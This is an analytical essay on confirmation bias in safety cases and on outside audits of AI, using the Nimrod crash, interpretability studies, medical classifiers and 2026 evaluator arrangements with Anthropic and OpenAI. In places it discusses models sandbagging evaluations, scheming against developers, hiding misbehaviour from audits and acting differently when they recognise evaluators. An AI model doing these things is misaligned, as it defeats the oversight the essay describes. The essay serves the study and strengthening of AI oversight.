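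The threat of liability gives companies another reason to be careful, but it did not prevent the failures at Boeing or PIP. PIP went into liquidation, leaving many patients to seek compensation elsewhere. Liability also depends on somebody tracing an injury to its cause. Investigators could use flight recorders to establish what MCAS had done, but when a classifier misses a collapsed lung, the patient may never learn that it had relied on chest drains, or even that software had set the order in which images were read.

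Some laboratories publish findings that reflect badly on their own work. Google DeepMind's researchers reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple probe, and Anthropic disclosed that its audit had missed a model trained to misbehave. These disclosures are evidence of candour, since a company that only wanted to look good would have made neither. But the DeepMind result counted against a research method, not a product awaiting approval, and the document in which Anthropic reported the failed audit still rated the overall risk as very low. An adverse finding that led a company to delay a release would be stronger evidence, because the company would have lost something by reporting it.

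## Confirmation bias in writing and reading safety cases

Hiring analysts with no stake in a product removes a conflict of interest, but confirmation bias can still lead an honest analyst to produce a one-sided safety case. People who expect a particular answer tend to look for evidence that fits it and to stop looking once they have found some.

Peter Wason demonstrated confirmation bias in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many suspected a rule such as "each number is two more than the last", proposed sets like 8, 10, 12, heard that these fitted, and announced their rule. The actual rule was only that the numbers must increase. Six students got it right with their first announcement. Proposing 1, 2, 5 would have exposed the mistake,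 but students who believed in a rule had little reason to try a set that broke it.

Engineers who expect their X-ray classifier to use the lungs might accept a reassuring heat map immediately but treat a worrying one as a software bug. Suppose they rerun every worrying map once, with different settings, and report the second result. Under the weaker error rates used earlier, a map looks reassuring for 70% of flawed models and 95% of sound ones. If the errors of the two runs are independent, 91% of flawed models get a reassuring map after the reruns. Before any analysis, the chance that a model is flawed is 10%. A reassuring map would lower it to 7.6% if the engineers reported every first result, but with the reruns it lowers it only to 9.2%, so about two-thirds of the reduction is lost.

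### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the UK government's inquiry, which published its report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod had a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could restart engines in flight. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management* reports that the duct ran through the bottom of a bay where fuel could pool. Haddon-Cave's later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), put the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees. The bay had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it. The inquiry concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling.

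Writing the safety case should have exposed this danger. Regulations introduced in 2002 required one for every military aircraft, and the Nimrod's took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

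Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's summary of what went wrong. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became a matter of filling in paperwork. BAE Systems listed the fire hazard from the duct as Hazard H73 but did not assess it properly, leaving it "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards, 40% were left open and 30% unclassified. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

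The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Engineers had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the air force began using the aircraft more intensively in the late 1990s. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused a disaster, so people came to regard leaks as normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The inquiry thought this should have been a "wake up call".

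Honest bias does not fully explain the failure. The inquiry also found that BAE Systems had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards remained open, and that budget cuts and reorganisation had distracted the ministry from safety. But the assumption of safety helps to explain why the project team and QinetiQ, who could have read the reports, did not look for the gaps. A regulator could make the same mistake with a classifier whose earlier version had run for years without a known accident, especially if nobody had been able to notice the patients it missed.

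Haddon-Cave called military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argued that a platform was safe instead of examining why it might not be. The review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", making them much shorter, and giving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft a major role in writing them. Few people at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them. Haddon-Cave still describes safety cases as invaluable when people use them properly.

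### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks confirmation bias comes from the task of writing a safety case. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that people who set out to write such an argument will notice and collect evidence of safety. She would have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe, as engineers do when they search for hazards.

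In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who helped set up Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, accepts the point about bias. He replies that this is why British and Australian offshore rules rely on a well-paid, expert regulator to challenge each case. He also disputes Leveson's unsourced statement that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. He cites a 2003 review which reported that some companies had never examined their operations so systematically until they had to write a safety case.

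Wilkinson's reply depends on readers who are less biased than the writers and know enough to object. The Nimrod case had two sets of readers, and both failed. Regulators of neural networks may be even less able to object, because few employ people who can tell a good feature analysis from a poor one.

Another reply is that every method of certification has this problem. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin argued that assessors read much the same documents whether or not those documents form a safety case, so any psychological effect should occur equally either way. That may be true of readers, but a writer who must pass a fixed test has less freedom to choose what to examine. Ladkin also said a study had established that the bias plays no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. But a reader can check every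 inference in a document without noticing that nobody investigated the hot duct. Ladkin preferred a narrow definition of the bias, but Leveson (2014) said in the same discussion that psychologists use a different one.

Neither critics nor defenders of safety cases have much data. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the criticism about bias credible and describe the evidence that safety cases improve safety as poor. This is a notable concession because all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. They add that the value of most other safety activities is just as hard to measure.

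Safety cases for AI have drawn similar objections. Feakins and colleagues report that the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt says safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a good answer for a developer who starts the safety case early, but a much weaker one for a developer who adds interpretability findings to a finished argument.

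### How people read explanations

Interpretability tools could counter the bias by showing people things they did not expect. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists use them this way. They gave 11 data scientists a dataset with planted problems, such as missing values and duplicate records, along with a trained model and an interpretability tool, which was either SHAP or a readable additive model with a graph for each input. They also surveyed 197 data scientists.

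Participants trusted the tools too much and often misused them. Few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. The researchers had planted problems for them to find, but some participants used a graph to explain away a suspicious pattern instead of investigating it. The study cannot separate confirmation bias from simple misunderstanding, but either would make a reader too easy to reassure. The participants were professional model builders, so a regulator cannot assume that technical training is enough to prevent either problem.

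*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measured how explanations affect the decisions of people advised by an AI system. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Adding an explanation made them more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The participants were online workers with little at stake. An official with weeks to study a filing might be more careful, but would also be reading explanations that somebody had selected.

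### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

In both brain imaging and interpretability research, analysts must reduce a huge number of activity measurements to a statement about what one part of a network does, and they make many defensible choices in doing so. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, measured how much those choices affect the results. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team used its preferred methods to test the same nine hypotheses, for example that activity in a certain region increased with the possible gain.

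No two teams analysed the scans the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a statistically significant effect. For three others only about 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. Teams sometimes reached opposite conclusions even though their intermediate maps of brain activity were very similar. Researchers who traded bets on the outcome expected far more positive results than the teams had found.

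The teams had no particular reason to want either answer, so their results varied because they were free to choose their analyses, not because they were biased. But at least four teams reported an effect for each hypothesis, so someone who expected that effect could have found a respectable analysis to support it. If 30% of reasonable analyses give a positive result, an analyst who tries up to three independent ones, stopping at the first positive result, will get one 66% of the time.

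Interpretability has no comparable study of this size. In the closest one, Krishna and colleagues found that attribution methods often disagreed and that people often chose between them by intuition.

### How the bias enters an interpretability report

A writer who needs six heat maps for a filing will probably look for clear ones, and the maps that show what the writer expected are the easiest to call clear. The writer may sincerely believe that the omitted maps are noisy. Choosing six images at random and printing all six heat maps would prevent this bias with almost no extra work.

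Naming a feature after the few inputs that activate it most strongly carries a similar risk, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to share one simple concept, but when the researchers used a different collection of texts, the top sentences for the same neuron seemed to share a different concept. An analyst who used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the name they gave the neuron.

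Suppose a feature in the X-ray classifier is active on 2,000 films, and the 20 strongest all show a chest drain. An analyst can infer almost nothing about the other 1,980 from those 20. If the analyst instead drew 60 of the 2,000 at random and all of them showed drains, they could claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the feature's films do. A second sample, drawn from all films with drains, would show how often the feature misses them. An analyst who is already sure that the feature detects drains is unlikely to draw either sample.

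Teams usually leave no record of unsuccessful searches. A team might test a dozen probes for deception, discard eleven that gave odd results, and report only the twelfth. The dead-salmon paper recommends randomised networks as a control. Comparing a finding with results from these networks can show whether it is better than chance, but not how many other probes the team discarded.

### Arguing that the system is unsafe

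Safety engineers have tried to build disagreement into the document. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference, and the writer of a safety case can be required to record each one and answer it. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, distinguishes three kinds, which might look like this for the claim that the X-ray classifier ignores drains:

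- A rebutting doubt is that the claim is false. Perhaps a hospital has reported that scores drop when it crops the drain out of a film.
- An undermining doubt is that the evidence is bad. Perhaps the heat maps came from an earlier version of the model.
- An undercutting doubt is that the evidence does not support the claim. Perhaps the method produces the same maps for a network with random weights.

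In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) recommends that writers treat each claim as a proposal that may be wrong. Each time they break a claim into narrower ones, they look for challenges before going further. Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump, which shows how to follow it but not whether it reduces bias.

The best practical evidence comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical equipment. The company prepared six safety cases for the product between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied outside auditors. For its 2018 certification, it asked engineers to argue that the system was unsafe and then tried to eliminate each argument. According to Hobbs, who works there, this uncovered more than 20 problems that everyone had missed. The company fixed some at once. For those that would take longer, it sent the certification body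 13 requests for time to carry out a repair plan.

Changing the question seems to have mattered. When managers asked whether programmers always published the results of an automatic code check, the answer was yes. When they instead asked whether anyone could think of an exception, some programmers said that people did not always repeat the check after revising their code. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report. An interpretability team could similarly be asked for the strangest heat map it had seen.

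Hobbs's account has no control group. A seventh review might have found some of these problems whatever the method, and Hobbs accepts that ordinary audits could have found all the examples described. Hobbs also ran an experiment on whether the notation used for a safety case affects its argument, described in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015). The 2019 paper cites the experiment as "some evidence" that one popular notation, a diagram that divides a safety goal into smaller goals, leads to confirmation bias.

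In an experiment reported in *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate studies of it. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce bias in their evaluations, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite was much more effective. A reviewer could put that question to a developer who has accepted one heat map and dismissed another.

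Recording doubts has limited value because the developer decides which ones to record and when they have been answered. A filing with 50 trivial defeaters, all resolved, may look more rigorous than one with three serious defeaters still open. If regulators treated every open defeater as a failure, they would encourage developers to record only the doubts they can resolve.

### Predictions and null results

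Preregistration limits an analyst's freedom because the analyst must state the method, the sample and the result that would count against the claim before running the analysis. The X-ray company might register the drain-removal test described earlier, on 300 films, and promise to withdraw its claim if any film exceeds the limit. In draft guidance, the FDA already asks device makers to fix their plans for performance tests in advance, so asking the same for interpretability analyses would require no new principle.

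There is some evidence from psychology that such commitments matter. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports found support for their first hypothesis. Researchers may choose the registered format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

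Preregistration is easier to evade with a neural network than in a drug trial. Trial sponsors register their analysis before doctors treat the patients, so no results exist yet. A company can try several analyses on a finished model in an afternoon, find one that gives a favourable result, and then register it. A regulator could prevent this by supplying test data that the company has never seen.

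The regulator also needs the null results, meaning the analyses that found nothing or gave no clear answer. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) showed why in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. The FDA had records of 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive, of which journals published 37. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and 3 appeared as negative. A doctor who read the journals would have seen almost uniform success, while the FDA could see that about half the trials had failed to show a clear benefit.

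The FDA could see this because it had a list of all the trials. An interpretability team could keep an equivalent list by having its software automatically log every analysis, along with the model version and settings. A reviewer could then count how many probes the team had tried before the one in the filing.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

These remedies all concern the writer, but Barrett and colleagues also propose a check on the person who approves the system. That person would write a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. They would have to show that they can explain the argument, follow its reasoning, predict how it would change if a piece of evidence proved weaker, challenge it, and say how to revise it. An official approving the X-ray company's system, for example, would have to be able to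 predict what would happen to the case if the heat maps proved unfaithful.

In the statement, the official lists what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. Officials may rely on somebody else's expertise if they explain why that is justified. They must also investigate any unease about the case as a possible defeater. For cases that look suspiciously tidy, Barrett and colleagues supply questions such as "Are awkward facts being excluded?" and whether doubts admitted in one part of the case are neutralised elsewhere. Either question might have helped a reader of the Nimrod safety case.

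Four people tried the method for 12 weeks on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They began with Google DeepMind's published argument that its model was unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes), and found serious defeaters they could not resolve. They eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. Writing the statements also made members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build.

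The team designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but never ran them, so the trial did not show whether the tests would catch an official who had misunderstood a safety case, or whether officials who passed would make better decisions. The team also lacked real evidence for the new controls and did not analyse how much doubt remained. The method's developer supported the team throughout, and the trial had no comparison group working without the method.

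## Independent and adversarial audits, proposed and tried

An official judging a company's heat maps or feature analysis can ask outsiders to audit them. Outsiders usually have less reason than the company to stop looking once they find a reassuring result. But the value of their audit depends on who pays for it, what they can examine and whether they can publish their findings.

### How to set up an audit

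The X-ray company could hire its own auditor, or the regulator could assign one and pay them from a fee charged to every applicant. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported pollution much more honestly under a system that included random assignment and central payment.

The auditor also needs access to the system. An auditor who has only the outputs could send films to the classifier and record the scores. One who has the weights could also compute heat maps, train probes and suppress a feature that responds to chest drains. The training data would show whether most patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain, and an engineer might tell the auditor that someone had noticed this pattern a year earlier.

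A blind audit prevents investigators from relying on hints, but blinding alone does not show how good the investigators are. If nobody knows whether the classifier relies on drains, nobody can check whether investigators are right when they report that it doesn't.

Most auditors earn the same fee whatever they find. Suppose a harder search costs an auditor an extra $5,000 per model and raises the chance of catching a fault, when there is one, from 22% to 70%. If 10% of models are faulty, the harder search catches an additional fault in 4.8% of models, so a bounty would have to exceed about $104,000 per fault to cover the extra cost. If somebody has planted faults in half of the models, a bounty of about $21,000 is enough. A bounty also encourages false alarms unless the auditor has to prove each fault.

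A company that controls which audit reports are published can hire auditors until one finds no problems, then release only that report. It could similarly try several attribution methods and submit only the most reassuring map.

### Proposals for outside audits

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI developers to account, because their effectiveness depends heavily on the institutions around them. Their proposals include a national incident-reporting system to help auditors decide where to look, and a board to oversee the auditors.

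*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to more than a system's outputs. Auditors who see only outputs cannot study the system's parts separately, and explanations based on outputs alone are often unreliable. Access to the weights lets auditors use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine internal activity and retrain the model. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, auditors found one of the sandbagging models only after they had permission to train it. The paper argues that auditors should also see code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results, and it suggests restricted interfaces, secure sites and legal agreements to limit leaks.

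Giving auditors more access to a model does not make a weak auditing method reliable. On the hardest AuditBench models, the automated auditor did slightly worse with tools that used the model's internals than with chat alone.

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before it releases it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an auditor cannot learn about by testing the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

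AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI companies, proposes four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest resembles existing outside tests, which are short and give evaluators limited access. The highest would provide enough confidence for an international treaty, so it would have to work even against a company trying to deceive its auditors. These levels would help readers because "independent" may currently describe either a week of testing or a year inside the company. But a high level describes how thoroughly auditors could look, and they could still rely on an interpretability method that misses most faults.

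*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes designing models for inspection from the start. A model would keep unalterable logs linking its decisions to internal circuits, and a certification body would repeat standard interventions on each new version. One such intervention is activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activity from a run where the model answers correctly into one where it fails. If the copied activity restores the right answer, the part of the model it came from probably matters to that behaviour. Insurers could use the test results to set premiums, and buyers could write the tests into contracts.

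Standard interventions would give a developer less freedom to choose a favourable analysis. The logs are less useful as evidence, because an unalterable record of a circuit's activity does not show what the circuit does. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", in which compelling explanations fail under scrutiny, and acknowledge that the tools and trained staff for such audits do not yet exist at scale.

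Checks that anybody can repeat would reduce the need to trust the auditor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important, as well as access. The X-ray company could publish its edited films, the code that removes the drains and a means of querying the classifier. A hospital could then rerun the test on its own patients' X-rays. But a developer could train the next version on the published films, so a regulator would need to keep some films secret.

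### An outside audit of skin-cancer classifiers

Academic researchers have already carried out an audit of this kind on medical AI. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five classifiers, including some from smartphone apps and some from academic research. The classifiers were meant to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that look like it.

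The team used generative networks to alter photographs of skin until a classifier changed its answer. Such a network G takes a photograph x and a target score c, and training pushes it towards three goals:

- The classifier f should give the altered image roughly the target score, so that f(G(x, c)) ≈ c.
- The altered image should look like a real photograph.
- The network should be able to recover the original, which discourages it from changing things that do not affect the score.

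The resulting two images appear to show the same patch of skin, but the classifier rates one as more likely to be melanoma. DeGrave's earlier COVID-19 study also used generated images, but those showed how positive and negative films differed in the data. In the skin study, the classifier's output guided the changes. Training a network to make such images normally involves calculating gradients through the classifier, so an auditor needs a working copy of the classifier, not just its outputs.

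Dermatologists then compared the images and described the medically meaningful differences. They could see, for example, that the altered mole had a different pattern of pigment. A heat map might have highlighted the mole without showing whether its colour, shape or border mattered.

The classifiers used some of the same signs as dermatologists, including patterns of pigment within the mark. They also used features that should not matter, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance depends partly on the camera and the lighting, so photographing the same mark under a lamp instead of by a window might change the result.

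For a safety case, the main advantage of this method is that nobody had to suspect colour balance beforehand. It can also reveal a cue spread over the whole image, which heat maps handle badly. An auditor can check the finding directly by changing only the colour balance of ordinary photographs and measuring how much the scores change.

The method could mislead an auditor in other ways. A generative network may change two features together because they usually occur together, even if the classifier uses only one. It may also fail to draw a feature that the classifier uses, and dermatologists may overlook changes that have no medical name. The audit produced good evidence of faults in these classifiers but did not measure how often the method detects faults. If the same procedure found nothing wrong with a sixth classifier, a regulator could not tell how likely it was to have missed a fault.

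### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders can also audit a safety case's argument. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a safety case based on inability. They argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model must be able to get around oversight (measured with five tests) and to reason about itself and its surroundings (measured with eleven). They concluded that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause such harm in real use, and they found no worrying level of either ability in the models they tested.

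A reviewer can accept every test score and still question the conclusion that the model cannot scheme successfully. That conclusion requires the tests to be easier than real scheming, because otherwise a model could fail them and still scheme successfully. It also requires the testers to have elicited the model's best performance. A model that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, would undermine the argument. Internal evidence could help if a probe could reliably distinguish a model that is unable to do a task from one that is pretending to be.

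Stephen Barrett, who co-wrote the study on decision-makers' understanding, led an external review of this case in 2026. When Barrett and colleagues reused the case for their imaginary robotics company, they withdrew one of its justifications for relying on oversight of the AI agent's code. They then examined what would happen if the company had to shut the agent down. The company might not respond immediately after detecting a problem, the agent's abilities might grow during the period the safety case covered, and its code might already be in robots that customers had bought.

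A developer's safety case may therefore be enough for the developer's own decision but not for a customer's. The X-ray company's evidence has the same limitation, because an audit of the classifier alone would not show whether a hospital could find and recall patients after discovering that the classifier relied on drains.

### The terms of METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. In the next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw material that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

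Another outside review caught an error in Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of the model, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A reader who saw only the summary of the survey could not have found this, but METR also had the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results of internal monitoring. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere.

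In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, published in October, had stricter conditions in one respect, because Anthropic could have vetoed it. They report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed their text.

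Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of employees. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and can publish without a veto. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive information. It says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

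Two reports in November came from what METR calls a high-access assessment. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw a private version of the company's report and extensive other data. They described every redaction important to their conclusions. Redaction was a bigger problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the removal, but readers could not weigh the missing evidence themselves. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

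Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents that companies use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of the companies removed anything important to its conclusions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access in September 2026. In November the company announced a pilot with four organisations, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

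The organisations have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by six people into whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.

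Goodfire's task is the most relevant to interpretability, because its researchers will analyse the models' internals. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, who will use them to improve training and safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests some independence. Its work may improve OpenAI's models, but an approver needs somebody whose main task is to test the company's claims.

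The table compares five arrangements with known terms.

| Evaluator and subject | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days with the model and its written reasoning | Anthropic could edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
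| METR, research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | A private risk report and extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
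| Transluce, OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

The agreements with OpenAI limit both publication and access. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides on each request for further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

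These rights to describe limits have already proved useful. In December, Apollo complained that its access was too narrow. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo's eventual report finds no problems, readers will know that there may still be some in what the team could not examine.

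### Ties, power and staff

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Embedding auditors could strengthen these ties. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects auditors to make friends at staff drinks and then find it harder to criticise.

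Yet Chiodo also says auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. An audit organisation could have one group collect evidence inside the company and another, with no contact with the company's staff, judge what the evidence supports. Refusing payment, as Transluce has done for its pilot, reduces financial conflicts of interest but does not address bias from friendships with staff.

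METR's published criticism is the best reply to the charge that it cannot be independent. METR called the evidence in one Anthropic report inadequate, and in November it thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold. In both reviews, METR still agreed that the risk was low. The risk may well have been low, so this agreement does not show bias, but METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use.

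Giving embedded evaluators lasting authority is a harder problem. Anthropic's chief executive compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Expelling evaluators would attract attention, which gives a company some reason to keep them, but it could more easily reduce the scope of their next assignment. A regulator could prevent this by making evaluators' access a condition of approval.

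Audit staff are also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every kind of role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. METR's six people at Anthropic and Apollo's six at OpenAI could not meet that standard across a whole company, though they might for one narrow claim.

Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that redactions would be a political and commercial question, not a technical one. Companies have good reason to keep training methods secret, but a regulator bound by confidentiality could read the full report even if the public version were redacted.

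Even an independent auditor with full access may change the behaviour they are trying to measure. Transluce found that models behave slightly differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, and that they tended to answer employees of AI laboratories more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. Embedded evaluators should therefore use several identities when they test models. A reliable readout of a model's internal state could also show when it had recognised them.

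### What auditors can measure a claim against

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that every developer should be able to make: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about subversion.

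Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that auditors can do much yet with companies' claims about risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that these claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape control. Cotra wants outside investigators to work like scientists instead, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies.

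The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions under which evaluators work, including payment and access, and Transluce will use it to document its pilot. The standard does not provide a test of whether an interpretability method is good enough, so an auditor can follow it fully and still have no agreed basis for deciding that a model is free of deception.

For now, open investigation suits broad questions, such as whether a language model might work against its developers, while a company with a narrower claim can state it in falsifiable terms and submit to an audit that produces a numerical result.

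### A blind audit with a measured detection rate

Suppose the X-ray company claims that no feature unrelated to disease changes its classifier's score by more than 0.05 in 1% of films or more. Nobody can test every such feature directly, so the company offers interpretability findings as evidence. A regulator could find out how much they are worth in five steps:

1. The company registers the claim and the result that would refute it. It hands over the final model, its training code and data, and its interpretability tools.
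2. A third party, which the regulator appoints and pays from a common fund, trains 80 copies of the classifier. It plants a different flaw in each of 40 copies and confirms that each flaw changes the scores. It trains the other 40 without planted flaws.
3. Auditors receive all 81 models in random order, with nothing to identify the real one. They spend the same time on each, decide whether it violates the claim and name any fault they suspect.
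4. The third party compares the verdicts with its records and publishes the detection and false-alarm rates, including every miss.
5. The regulator uses those rates to weigh the verdict on the real classifier.

Even the copies without planted flaws may rely on chest drains if the company's data lead a classifier to do so. The third party should therefore test any fault that auditors report in these copies, for example by editing out the drain, before counting the report as a false alarm. If the test confirms the fault, the real classifier may have it too.

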